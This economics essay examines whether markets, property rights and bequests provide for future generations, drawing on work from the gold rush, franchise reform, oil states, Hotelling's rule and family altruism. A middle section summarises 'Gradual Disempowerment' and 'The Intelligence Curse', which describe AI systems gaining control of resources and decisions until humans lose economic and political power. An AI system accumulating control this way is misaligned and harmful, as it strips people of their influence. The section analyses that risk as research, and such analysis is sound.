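The parent's motive also matters. A parent who leaves $20,000 because she enjoys giving, or because she dies before spending her savings, has no particular reason to leave more when her child's taxes rise. Barro also simplifies by treating family lines as separate, since children have two parents and marriage joins families. *Is Everything Neutral?* traces these links and finds that, if everyone were altruistic in Barro's way, even taxes and prices would not affect what people do.

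## The view that rights last only while their holders are needed or feared

An owner can save coal or oil for later only if other people respect her claim to it. The other two views assume they will. On the bleakest view, people respect property only while its owner is useful to them or able to hurt them.

The argument for this view starts from the cost of enforcing rights. Police and courts cost money, and everyone who respects a right gives up what they could gain by ignoring it. A government has good reasons to bear this cost for a factory worker, who pays taxes and can strike, riot or vote. It gets no such return from protecting those who produce nothing and threaten nobody. They can lose their rights without anyone abolishing them, because officials can stop enforcing them or let inflation shrink a benefit.

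The Bengal famine of 1943 fits this view. Calcutta's workers had guaranteed food, while farm laborers, who mattered less to the war effort, starved. Future people are weaker than either group, since they cannot work for living people or fight them. If the view is right, they would keep the property Norgaard wants to give them only until somebody powerful wanted it.

### Gold claims in California

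Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, studied how people divided a valuable resource without a government to set the rules. A carpenter found gold at John Sutter's sawmill in January 1848. Within three weeks the American military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights and put nothing in their place. He could not have enforced new rules anyway, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and were deserting to look for gold.

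Sutter asked miners near the mill for up to half of what they found, citing an agreement with the local Indians. He later came down to a third. That summer a party from Oregon refused to pay anything, and the charge ended.

Nearly every miner carried a gun in 1848, but there was little violence because miners lost less by moving to a new site than by fighting over an old one. Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave one person sole rights to a piece of gold land. Land became scarce when tens of thousands of people arrived in 1849. Miners began to hold meetings where they marked out individual claims and promised to help each other drive off intruders. One miner warned in a notice that "shotgun amendments" backed up the district's law.

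Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these contracts, and in every case the miners had settled the terms by majority vote. He reasons that without a contract they would have fought over the land. If miners can shoot about equally well, the larger side wins a fight, so the smaller side has to accept its terms. Suppose ten miners hold 1,000 feet of riverbank, or 100 feet each, and forty armed newcomers arrive. An equal division gives everyone 20 feet, and the original ten cannot insist on more. In one real case, newcomers to a stretch of river far outnumbered the claim holders, called a meeting and voted to cut claims to 40 feet, and the holders gave in.

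Force does not explain everything in Umbeck's evidence. The same meeting let miners choose plots in order of arrival, which left many of the newcomers with nothing. Contracts also commonly kept a sick miner's claim for him, even though he could not easily defend it. A healthy miner had a selfish reason to support that rule, since he might fall ill himself, but he also had to trust others to keep it.

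*Order Without Law?* disputes that the claims were secure. It finds that the mining codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of holders, which led to constant insecurity and lawsuits. This undermines Umbeck's account of an orderly system, but it fits the broader idea that property is insecure when many people want it and no authority protects it.

### Why elites extended the vote

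A crowd can threaten a government much as the newcomers threatened the claim holders. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this to explain why rich Europeans in the nineteenth century gave poor people the vote, knowing that the poor would use it to tax them. They argue that the poor would not have believed a promise of money, because they were dangerous only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and the elite would have had no reason to keep paying once the danger passed, whereas the vote let the poor set taxes in quiet years too.

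An example with invented numbers shows when the promise fails. Suppose 80 poor people earn $10,000 a year each and 20 rich people earn $60,000. A revolt would destroy half the economy, and the poor would share the rest, getting $12,500 each. Taxes cannot exceed 40 percent, because at higher rates people would move their work out of the taxable economy. If the government collects that much and divides it equally among everyone, each poor person ends up with $14,000 and each rich person with $44,000.

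Let q be the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and suppose people give each year 5 percent less weight than the one before. In a dangerous year, a promise of transfers in dangerous years only is worth this much a year to a poor person, in thousands of dollars:

14 − 4 × 0.95 × (1 − q)

| What happens | Yearly value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| No transfers and no revolt | $10,000 |
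| Transfers in dangerous years, which are one in ten | $10,600 |
| Revolt | $12,500 |
| Transfers in dangerous years, which are eight in ten | $13,200 |
| The poor get the vote | $14,000 |

If dangerous years are rare, the poor prefer revolt to a promise of money, and only the vote will stop them. Once the chance of a dangerous year, q, is above about 0.6, the promise is enough to prevent revolt and the elite can keep power. A poor population that is always ready to revolt may therefore get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy.

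Their strongest historical evidence is the timing of reforms. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, said in 1831 that he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden's Conservatives resisted full democracy until workers' protests in November 1918 looked like the start of a revolution. Redistribution followed the expansion of voting rights. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and between 1906 and 1914 the government introduced state pensions and health and unemployment insurance.

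The vote is a firmer promise than a handout, but governments can still take it away. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of February 1848, then disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the poor have it.

Women's suffrage is harder to explain by need or fear. British suffragettes bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think the suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution, and credit the reform mostly to changed attitudes toward women. They also say that votes for women did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. Moral change may be enough to win rights that take little from the powerful, but it is unclear whether it can protect rights that take a lot.

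### An economy that needs workers and customers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a future in which AI replaces human work. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want their money, and most people have money because somebody wants their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and the labor share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. On this account, the economy serves human wants because humans do most of the producing and buying.

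People also steer the economy deliberately, by striking, boycotting companies or refusing to work in industries they consider harmful. These methods work only if the people using them are hard to replace. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a tobacco company could use AI to do the jobs that good recruits avoid.

In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans stay rich in absolute terms but hold a shrinking share of the economy. Wages fall toward zero as a share of income, and people live on investments, government transfers or a basic income. AI systems control more of the resources and make more of the decisions about investment and suppliers, so businesses increasingly cater to them. Economic growth looks excellent, but most of it may go into things like computing infrastructure that serve no human purpose.

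In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to afford basic needs although the economy around them is rich. This could happen in several ways:

- AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. A household that has $50,000 a year and spends $10,000 of it on food and heat cannot get by if those prices rise sixfold, however cheap entertainment becomes.
- Companies stop maintaining the supply chains that humans need, because human customers are too small a part of the market. Some necessities become expensive and then unavailable.
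- Markets become too fast and complicated for people to take part in. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

Food prices would hurt people here as they hurt the tenth villager, with data centers in place of the pigs. But the pigs' owner meant to sell pork to people. If human owners keep control of AI and spend the profits on themselves, the economy will still serve human wants, though perhaps only those of a very few people. The argument for both outcomes therefore depends on AI systems gaining control, or on most people owning too little to live on. Whether income from capital would prevent that depends on how fast the two kinds of wealth grow.

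Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. Mason could not govern the gold fields because his soldiers could desert, which an automated army could not do. Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with asking the state to make up for lost wages, because citizens who live on state payments have little economic power over the government, while the government gains a great deal of power over them.

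### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares income from AI to income from oil. Drago and Laine think governments and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. A government funded by taxes gains from building schools because educated workers earn more, but one funded by oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to port.

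They argue that the same would be true of a government that lives on taxes from AI companies. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would gain nothing by paying for them. In some ways AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Farmers and shopkeepers can also still earn a living after an oil discovery, whereas full automation, in which machines can do all economically valuable work, would take away people's wages while also freeing the government from needing those people.

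But oil states vary widely in how well their people live. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each had a little over $8,000 per person in oil and other resource income between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

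Eibl and Hertog trace the difference to fear. Oman's rulers faced organized movements to overthrow them, and they used oil money to win the public over. Across many countries, Eibl and Hertog found that secondary school enrollment in the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher in oil states facing such threats than in oil states without them. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because better clinics do not satisfy people who want their own country. Omanis gained from being feared, even though the state hardly needed their taxes.

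Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down revolts with drones. They also expect rulers who give in to a threat to return to repression when they can. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic about welfare programs, which tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. But that protection also depends on rulers fearing the opposition, so it would weaken if opposition became hopeless.

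Norway escaped the resource curse another way. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strong democracies did not.

The curse is also less certain than the essays suggest. Most studies find that oil reduces public welfare, but Eibl and Hertog point out that these studies usually compare oil states with other countries at the same income. Since oil raises income, a country that would be poor without it is compared with one that grew rich through industry. The few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves health and education on average. Rulers may neglect their people and still leave them better off than they would have been without the oil, though people in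 those countries could still work.

### People who receive money without working

Rich democracies already support millions of people whose work nobody needs. Public pensions are among the largest items in most of their budgets, and governments also pay people whose disabilities keep them from ever holding a job. This support has lasted for generations. If rights depended on economic usefulness alone, politicians would have cut these payments long ago.

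Defenders of the bleak view answer that these people have other kinds of power. Pensioners vote, and many have working children who would have to support them if the state did not. Workers also expect to grow old and know that an accident could disable them, so they protect pensioners and disabled people for the same reason that healthy miners protected a sick man's claim. With full automation, nobody would have working relatives or expect to retire from a job. People would still have the vote and whatever concern they have for one another.

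Both sides can explain why pensions last, so pensions cannot settle the matter. Foreign aid is one better test, because the recipients cannot vote in the donor country and few taxpayers there expect to end up in their position. Most rich countries give well under 1 percent of national income, far less than they spend on their own pensioners. That favors the bleak view. The fact that they give anything counts against it, but some aid is given to buy influence rather than out of concern.

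People born with severe disabilities who have no living family would be a fairer comparison. They live under the same laws as pensioners, but no working adult expects to become one of them, and many cannot campaign or vote. If governments short of money cut this group's benefits much more deeply than pensions, power probably explains most of the difference. If they cut both equally, moral concern or respect for law must account for much of the protection this group receives.

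Researchers could also test this view by tracking benefits after their recipients lose power. If a coup ended elections in an oil-rich country, the new rulers would not need most people's taxes or votes. If the bleak view is right, they would keep paying soldiers and city crowds, who could overthrow them, but gradually stop paying disabled people in remote villages.

AI may eventually provide a more direct test. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from companies rather than workers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If they are right, governments will spend less of national income on schools and on people without work when that share rises steeply, even if elections continue. If spending holds up, people can keep their claims through votes or public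 concern after the state stops needing their labor.

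## Whether markets conserve exhaustible resources for later generations

If competing owners hold oil and metals back for later buyers, the scarcity rent on each barrel or ton should rise at about the rate of interest. Market prices should then rise too, unless extraction gets cheaper. Economists have tested this prediction against prices going back to 1870, and Livernois (2009) reviews their findings in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*.

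### Prices since 1870

Barnett and Morse found no rising trend in inflation-adjusted mineral prices between 1870 and 1957, even though mining had expanded enormously. In 1982 Margaret Slade thought that many of the eleven metals and fuels she studied had followed a U-shaped price trend, reaching a low in the 1960s and then starting to climb. Prices would move this way if better technology lowered costs at first and depletion eventually outweighed it. Later statistical work cast doubt on this trend. When Lee, List and Strazicich (2006) allowed for sudden jumps in the same eleven prices up to 1990, they found more falling trends than rising ones. No price clearly rose over the whole period, though zinc came close.

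Even the direction of a price trend can depend on how economists measure inflation. Standard price indexes overstate inflation, partly because they are slow to count improvements in quality, so old prices look too high when adjusted for it. After correcting for this bias, the real price of copper rises between 1870 and 2000 instead of falling.

Hotelling's rule concerns scarcity rent, which researchers usually have to estimate. Farrow used confidential monthly records from one underground mine from 1975 to 1981, and the rule fitted them only if the interest rate was negative. Data from fourteen Canadian copper mines did not fit the rule either. Slade and Thille (1997) studied the same mines but allowed for the risk of holding copper. They could no longer reject the rule, but they warned that their test was too weak to confirm it.

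The best result comes from timber. Trees several hundred years old are in effect a nonrenewable resource. Logging firms in the Pacific Northwest bid at public auctions for the right to cut them, so the bids are a nearly direct measure of the scarcity rent. Livernois, Thille and Zhang found that the bids fitted a version of the rule with an interest rate of 8.6 percent, although this test was weak too. Estimates of the remaining old forest probably changed little during the study, whereas mining companies keep revising their estimates of ore reserves.

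### How much of the price is scarcity rent

Studies of Canadian nickel put scarcity rent at about 5 percent of the metal's value or less. For oil and coal, Hart and Spiro (2011) conclude in *The elephant in Hotelling's room* that scarcity rents were historically marginal or nonexistent and almost certainly do not dominate prices today. Hamilton (2008) found in *Understanding Crude Oil Prices* that scarcity rent was a negligible part of the oil price in 1997, but thought it might be starting to matter.

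Scarcity rent can be small even when owners foresee a shortage perfectly. In the 1970s Canada's known nickel reserves were about seventy times what it mined in a year. If nickel runs short in seventy years and then carries a scarcity rent of $100 a ton, that rent is worth about $3.30 today at 5 percent interest. An owner who foresees the shortage will therefore add only $3.30 a ton to the current price, and buyers will hardly use less. Ten years before the shortage, the rent will be about $61. Hotelling's mechanism could work exactly as he described and still do little for people seventy years away until the shortage is close.

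### Oil wells in Texas

Owners of working oil wells have much less choice about when to sell than Hotelling assumed. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that production from existing wells in Texas did not respond to oil prices, while drilling responded strongly. Underground pressure limits how fast a well can produce, and that pressure falls as the oil comes out. An owner who holds back 1,000 barrels this year can't add them all to next year's output. She gets them gradually over the remaining life of the well, and by then the price may have dropped again.

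In 1998 and 1999, oil was very cheap and futures markets implied that its price would rise faster than the rate of interest. By Hotelling's rule, owners should have stopped pumping. But the NBER's *Oil Prices and Production* (2014) explains that running wells at full flow could still be profitable, because owners could not sell all the delayed oil when the price was best. Their real decision is when to drill. The Texas data cover 1990 to 2007, so they show owners planning over the life of a well, which is much shorter than the time between those owners and people born in 2100.

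The same limit may explain what buyers pay for oil in the ground. In the simplest version of Hotelling's theory, a barrel in the ground is worth the profit from selling it today, because that profit will grow at the rate of interest. Buyers usually pay about half that. The economist Morris Adelman concluded that the evidence had thoroughly discredited Hotelling's rule. Davis and Cairns replied that a buyer who must wait years for the oil to flow should pay less, and that under realistic assumptions the price should be about half that profit.

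### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that metals would not become more expensive. Ehrlich had warned that population growth would exhaust the world's resources. He and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. The loser would pay the difference between $1,000 and the price of the same quantities in 1990, adjusted for inflation. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

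Simon won partly because he was lucky in the decade the bet covered. The price of tin, for example, crashed in 1985 when an international agreement to support it collapsed. Economists who reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60 percent of them.

Simon would have lost a bet that ran from 2001 to 2007. By Livernois's figures, real prices rose over that period by an average of 36 percent a year for nickel, 26 percent for copper and 18 percent for tin. Simon would have owed at least $1,600, even if the chromium and tungsten had become worthless. The boom does not support Hotelling either, because prices rose much faster than any plausible interest rate.

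### Two readings of cheap minerals

Simon attributed the long record of flat or falling prices to people finding new deposits and inventing substitutes faster than they use up the old ones. Oil fits this explanation well. In 1987 the U.S. Geological Survey saw no more than a 5 percent chance that 222 billion barrels or more remained to be discovered and developed worldwide. Livernois calculates that the world produced 478 billion barrels over the next two decades, and it still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. If owners had held oil back in 1987 because they feared a shortage, they would have made people poorer for no good reason.

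The less comforting explanation is that owners never priced in distant scarcity. Robert Cairns, who studied the nickel industry, says mining firms don't try to include scarcity rent when they decide how much to produce. Their managers worry about volatile markets, new technology and costs. Slade (1992) adds that market failures involving shared and environmental resources can keep prices below the true value of the resources people use up. If this explanation is right, minerals stayed cheap because explorers and inventors kept succeeding, and owners would have done little to prepare for a time when those efforts failed.

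Prices alone cannot settle whether markets conserve exhaustible resources. Livernois simulated a market that obeyed Hotelling's rule and added improving technology, four surprise discoveries and small random shocks. For the first fifty or sixty of the simulation's hundred periods, the rule would have been hard to detect. Shortsighted owners could produce a similar price record for as long as discoveries continued. Once discoveries stopped, prices would start rising well before the shortage if owners were farsighted, giving people time to adapt, but would jump only when the shortage arrived if owners were shortsighted.

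### Insecure owners leave oil and cut trees

In the oil example, owners who might lose their title sold more now and left less for later. Bohn and Deacon (1997) tested this idea across countries in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*. They worked out which political conditions, such as the type of government and the frequency of revolutions, went with high or low investment. They then combined these conditions into an index of how secure ownership was, and compared the index with the use of forests and oil.

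The results for forests fitted the usual view. An increase of one standard deviation in security, a typical difference between countries, improved the five-year change in forest cover by 2.3 percentage points, about half the average change. Contrary to that view, the same increase in security went with 46 percent more oil drilling and about 25 percent faster production from known reserves.

The reason is that drilling takes a large investment before it earns anything. Suppose interest is 5 percent and an owner has a 15 percent chance each year of losing her property. She has a tree worth $100 now and $110 next year, and she could drill a well that costs $1 million and earns $300,000 a year for five years.

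| | Secure title | 15 percent yearly risk of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of cutting the tree next year | $105, so she waits | $89, so she cuts it now |
| Value today of the well's earnings | $1.3 million, so she drills | $0.83 million, so she leaves the oil |

Once the wells exist, the risk can work the other way. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, production was faster when ownership was less secure.

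These results come mainly from comparing different countries. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself over time, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect on oil, so some other difference between stable and unstable countries could explain the oil result. The effect on forests halved and lost statistical significance when they used a method less sensitive to extreme cases.

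Insecurity is a poor way to conserve oil for later generations even if the results are right. A drop of one standard deviation in security also went with a drop in total investment equal to 4.3 percent of national output. People born later in such a country would inherit more oil but fewer roads and factories. Whether they would be worse off depends on how well roads and factories can make up for oil.

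### Solow's answer

Solow (1992) argued in a lecture that the living owe later generations the capacity to live at least as well as people live now, but usually not any particular mineral. Like Simon, he values copper for what it does, so a generation may use up the copper if it leaves something equally productive, such as machines, skills or scientific knowledge. Solow assumes that labor, equipment and renewable resources can always replace some of a scarce mineral on reasonable terms, though each further replacement costs more. Without that assumption, he says, the economy would eventually stop, like a watch that can be wound only once.

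The Canadian economist John Hartwick showed that a society can keep consumption steady from one generation to the next if it invests all its scarcity rents in buildings, equipment and other lasting capital, a result known as Hartwick's rule. Solow called consuming the rents from mining, rather than mining itself, the "cardinal sin."

Suppose a mine earns an island $10 million a year in scarcity rent for twenty years and then closes. The islanders put some of the rent into a fund that earns 3 percent a year after inflation. They spend the earnings but never withdraw the deposits.

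| Share of rent saved | Spending from the mine and fund in year 1 | In year 20 | Every year after the mine closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | $5.7 million | $6 million |
| A quarter | $7.5 million | $8.9 million | $1.5 million |
| None | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |

Only the islanders who save all their income from the mine avoid a fall in spending when it closes. To do this, the first islanders have to forgo any benefit from the mine in its first year and live on their other income.

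Norway comes close to the first row. The government puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests abroad, and in a normal year it aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it estimates at 3 percent. Alaska is closer to the second row. Its constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the fund's earnings have paid for a yearly dividend to residents. The state can still follow Hartwick's rule if it invests the rest of its oil income in things like schools and roads, but not if it spends that money on running costs or lower taxes.

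Alaska has saved less than Norway but protects its savings more firmly. Its legislature cannot spend the fund's principal unless voters amend the constitution, while Norway's parliament could change its spending limit by an ordinary vote.

Norway's large oil profits are consistent with Hart and Spiro. The world price has to cover the cost of the most expensive oil that buyers still need, so a field that is cheap to run can earn a large profit even if the world has plenty of oil left. Norwegians will still stop earning that profit when the field runs dry, so they have good reason to save the money.

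Solow admits that everyday market prices, especially volatile resource prices, do not reflect the foresight his theory requires, and he wants economists to correct them. If owners do overlook distant scarcity, rents calculated from market prices will be too low, and a country that follows Hartwick's rule will invest too little.

### What national wealth accounts show

The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* applies Solow's idea to 151 countries. It adds up the value of factories and roads, natural resources, workers' future earnings and net foreign assets. The test is whether real wealth per person falls. If it does not, later people should inherit at least the same opportunities to produce and consume.

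By this measure, the world passed between 1995 and 2020, when real wealth per person rose 21 percent. But real wealth per person fell or barely changed in 27 countries, most of them poor. Oil, gas and minerals fell by only 1 percent per person, because discoveries and new technology nearly made up for extraction and population growth. According to the World Bank's *Revisiting comprehensive wealth*, renewable resources fell by over 20 percent, and marine fish stocks by over 45 percent.

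That favors Simon on minerals, but the accounts leave out a lot. The World Bank's *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth* explains that they exclude the atmosphere and the high seas, which nobody owns, and that valuing water is not yet feasible. About 60 percent of the wealth they do count is workers' expected earnings, which would shrink if labor lost its value. The worldwide average also does not show who will inherit this wealth. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have half the world's people but 7 percent of its wealth.

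The World Bank also assumes in its accounts that one kind of asset can easily replace another. Suppose a town has 100 fishing boats and enough fish to fill them. If half the fish disappear and the town builds new boats worth as much as the lost fish, its total wealth is unchanged, but its catch is half what it was. The Bank accepts that its assumption is unlikely to hold where resources are scarce and overused. It gives fertile land and clean water as examples of things that other assets cannot replace.

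Solow made an exception for places like Yosemite, which people want to keep for their own sake. Clean water and fish stocks are a more serious problem for his view, because people need them to produce other things. His answer is persuasive for copper, since engineers have found substitutes for many of its uses. But if a fishery collapses, later generations may have the money to buy fish and find none for sale.

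### What would settle the dispute

Livernois thinks a fair test of Hotelling's rule must allow for new technology and for changes in owners' beliefs about their reserves. One way would be to study deposits that nobody can mine for decades. Suppose a government announced a credible ban on a mineral's main use from 2070, and nothing else changed. If owners look that far ahead, deposits that would open after 2070 should soon sell for less. If their price did not move, this would be strong evidence that owners ignore distant scarcity.

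Even farsighted owners might leave later people worse off, so testing Solow's answer takes different evidence. Researchers could study regions that used up a mine, forest or fishery, and compare living standards there a generation later with those in similar regions that still had theirs. If regions that invested the income did as well as those that kept the resource, and regions that spent it did worse, Solow would be right about that resource. If even the regions that invested fell behind, their investments would not have made up for the lost resource, and protecting it would have served later people better.

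## Whether bequests represent future people

Owners who ignore a shortage seventy years away might still save for their own grandchildren. In Barro's model, parents who leave bequests adjust them to offset government transfers between generations, and by caring about their children they indirectly provide for all their later descendants. Economists can test the model against what families spend, give and leave in bequests.

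### Tests on family spending

In the altruism model, parents and their grown children behave like one household, and each spends according to the family's total resources, whoever earned the money. A woman who earned twice as much as her brother would eat no better than he did, because their parents would help him until he could spend as much as she did. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1989), in *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?*, tested this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that keeps interviewing children after they leave home. They found strong evidence against the model, even among rich parents with poor children, where help should be most common.

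*Consumption and the extended family* (Choi, McGarry and Schoeni, 2016) reprints the three economists' 1992 estimates. Across all households, those with 10 percent more income spent about 2.9 percent more on food. When related households were compared with each other, those with 10 percent more income still spent 2.4 percent more, whereas the altruism model predicts no difference.

People cut back on food last, so food may be a poor guide to the rest of a family's budget. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on total spending between 1999 and 2011, and found less support for altruism. A relative with 10 percent more income than another tended to spend about 3.6 percent more, or 4.1 percent more on a fuller measure available from 2005. Relatives' income affected a household's spending about a sixth as much as its own income did. Relatives seem to help each other a little but keep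 separate budgets.

A second test looks at gifts directly. Suppose a government takes a dollar from a son and gives it to his parents, who already give him money. In Barro's model, they would hand him the whole dollar. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1995), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, found that parents gave less than 13 cents. Altonji and Villanueva (2003), in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, found that gifts rose by about 5 cents for each extra dollar the parents had and fell by about 8 cents for each extra dollar the child had.

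The one-dollar test may be too strict. McGarry (2012), in *Dynamic Aspects of Family Transfers*, points out that parents don't know what their children will earn later. A mother whose son loses $1,000 this year may suspect that he will earn less next year too, so she gives him some money now and keeps some back. In McGarry's model, the prediction of a full dollar holds only if this year's income doesn't help predict next year's. Among the American families she followed from 1992 to 2008, about 14 percent of children had received a gift in any one survey, but 46 percent received one at least once, and parents tended to give when a child's income dropped.

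So parents do respond to need, and a single year's gifts understate how much. But whatever a mother keeps back for a poorer child should reach him eventually, at the latest through her will.

### Who gets the estate

The altruistic theory of bequests predicts that a parent with $600,000, a daughter who is a surgeon and a son who cleans offices will leave most of the money to the son. In *Bequest Behavior and the Effect of Heirs' Earnings*, Wilhelm (1996) found little support for this pattern in federal estate tax returns. According to McGarry (1999), almost 90 percent of the parents in Wilhelm's data divided their estates roughly equally. In her own results, gifts during life favored poorer children, but bequests did not.

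Parents who divide their estates equally may still care about their children's needs. *Unequal bequests* (Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso, 2023) describes a theory in which children take their share of an estate as a sign of how much their parents loved them. A caring parent might then split the estate evenly to avoid hurting anyone, and help the poorer child through gifts that the others never see. Nobody has tested whether siblings are unaware of those gifts. Even if the theory is right, bequests would not adjust to the heirs' circumstances in the way Barro's argument requires.

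Equal division has also become less common. Among American parents over 50 with a will and more than one child, the share planning unequal bequests rose from about 27 percent in 1995 to more than 36 percent in 2014. Francesconi and colleagues found these plans mostly in families with stepchildren or with a child the parent never saw. The parents were responding to how close they felt to each child, which is different from how much the child needed. Of the people in the survey who died, 38 percent had no will, so state law divided what they left. In Europe, *Bequest Division* (Lekfuangfu, Olivera and Van Kerm, 2025) found unequal bequests where children differed in income, which fits altruism better, but also where they differed in sex or in how much care they had given.

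The link with care suggests that some parents use bequests as payment. Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1985 that a parent with wealth and at least two possible heirs can encourage a child to visit by threatening to leave the money to another heir. They found that children gave more attention to parents who had more wealth to leave, but only in families with more than one child. Robert Pollak objected that the threat is credible only if the parent doesn't mind which child inherits. In more recent Swedish estate records, however, children who gave a parent more support inherited more than their siblings, which fits the idea of exchange.

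To the extent that people use bequests to get attention from their heirs, bequests do nothing for distant descendants. A great-grandchild who will be born in 2090 can't call her great-grandparent now. In her own family, as in the oil market, she has nothing to offer the person who holds the property.

### How much parents mean to leave

Old people also save because they might live to 100 or need years of nursing care, and their heirs get whatever is left. *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2025) attributes only about 13 to 19 percent of their saving to a wish to leave bequests, roughly as much as it attributes to fear of medical bills. The wish is about as strong among people with low incomes as among the rich.

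Altonji and Villanueva estimated that parents leave their children between 2 and 3 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources as a bequest, and give them about 2 cents once they are adults. By their rough calculation, parents spend about five times as much of that dollar on raising children and sending them to college. Most of the advantage that rich parents pass on comes through their children's higher earnings.

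Defenders of the dynastic view can fairly count this spending as providing for the next generation. But it goes to children who are already alive, and it does not keep any copper in the ground. A skilled workforce helps later generations only if each generation trains the next.

### One heir and a thousand ancestors

Suppose parents were much more altruistic than these studies suggest, and each generation gave the next 80 percent of the weight it gave itself. The tenth generation, about three hundred years away, would still get only about 11 percent.

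That 11 percent is split among all of a person's descendants in the tenth generation. If every couple has two children and the family lines never cross, there are 1,024 of them, so each gets about a hundredth of 1 percent. Each descendant also has 1,024 ancestors in the present generation, and if those ancestors pooled their concern, it would total 11 percent. But they can't pool it, because they don't know who will marry whom.

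A great-great-grandchild descends from eight couples in the present generation, most of them strangers to each other. Suppose $8,000 spent now would keep a good well in use for her, and each couple would pay $2,000 to ensure she has it. Together they value the well at $16,000, twice its cost. But no couple will pay $8,000 for something it values at $2,000, and each would be happy to let the other seven pay. As a result, the well is not kept in use, even though all eight couples care about her.

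Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen argued in the 1960s that people may be unwilling to save for later generations on their own but willing if everyone else has to. Herman Daly and John Cobb later applied this argument to family trees. The more distant a descendant is, the more people alive today share her as an heir, and the more saving for her resembles providing a public good. Daly and Cobb concluded that a community has to provide for its distant future together. The parents in Howarth and Norgaard's model, who cared about everyone's children and gave nothing, had the same problem. In Daly and Cobb's argument, it arises even when people care only about their own descendants, because marriage gives different families descendants in common.

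### If every family were linked

*Is Everything Neutral?*, by Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell, shows how marriages between families can cancel the effect of a tax. Suppose the Alders' daughter marries the Birches' son, and each set of parents gives the young couple $50,000. The government then taxes the Alders $10,000 and gives it to the Birches. If the Alders cut their gift to $40,000 and the Birches raise theirs to $60,000, the couple still has $100,000 and both sets of parents can spend as much as before. Nobody has a reason to do anything else, so the tax changes nothing.

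The Birches' other child may marry a Carter, which links the Alders to the Carters as well. With two children per couple, each couple shares children or grandchildren with ten others, and each of those ten has links of its own. Bernheim and Bagwell used the mathematics of random networks to estimate how many of 25 million couples would be linked. Links through children alone would join more than 86 percent of them, and links through grandchildren would join all but about 1,100. Fewer couples would be linked in reality, because people tend to marry locally and some have no children, but a few marriages between communities are enough to connect them.

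If money flowed freely along all these links, taxing the rich to help the poor would have no effect, because gifts between relatives would return the money. Taxes on wages would not discourage work. Even prices would not matter, since a worker whose employer cut her wage would get the difference back through gifts from relatives. Bernheim and Bagwell argue that since taxes and prices obviously do matter, families cannot be behaving as Barro assumed. They suspect that most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than hear that a brother or sister had won it, whereas Barro's assumption implies they shouldn't care who wins.

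The debt result also needs the long links, so the model can't be defended by saying that it works over short distances and that parents will offset a public debt their own children will repay even if they ignore the Carters. Suppose the government gives every couple $10 today and takes $10 from every couple in the next generation. The Alders gain $10, while their two married children's households lose $20. To offset the full loss, the Alders have to rely on both sets of in-laws for the other $10, and the in-laws have to rely on the families their other children married into.

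The web also gives parents a reason to spend all their money and leave nothing. If today's children will all make gifts to children of their own, any extra money a parent leaves will spread through the links across the whole population. She would bear the full cost of the bequest, but her own descendants would keep almost none of it.

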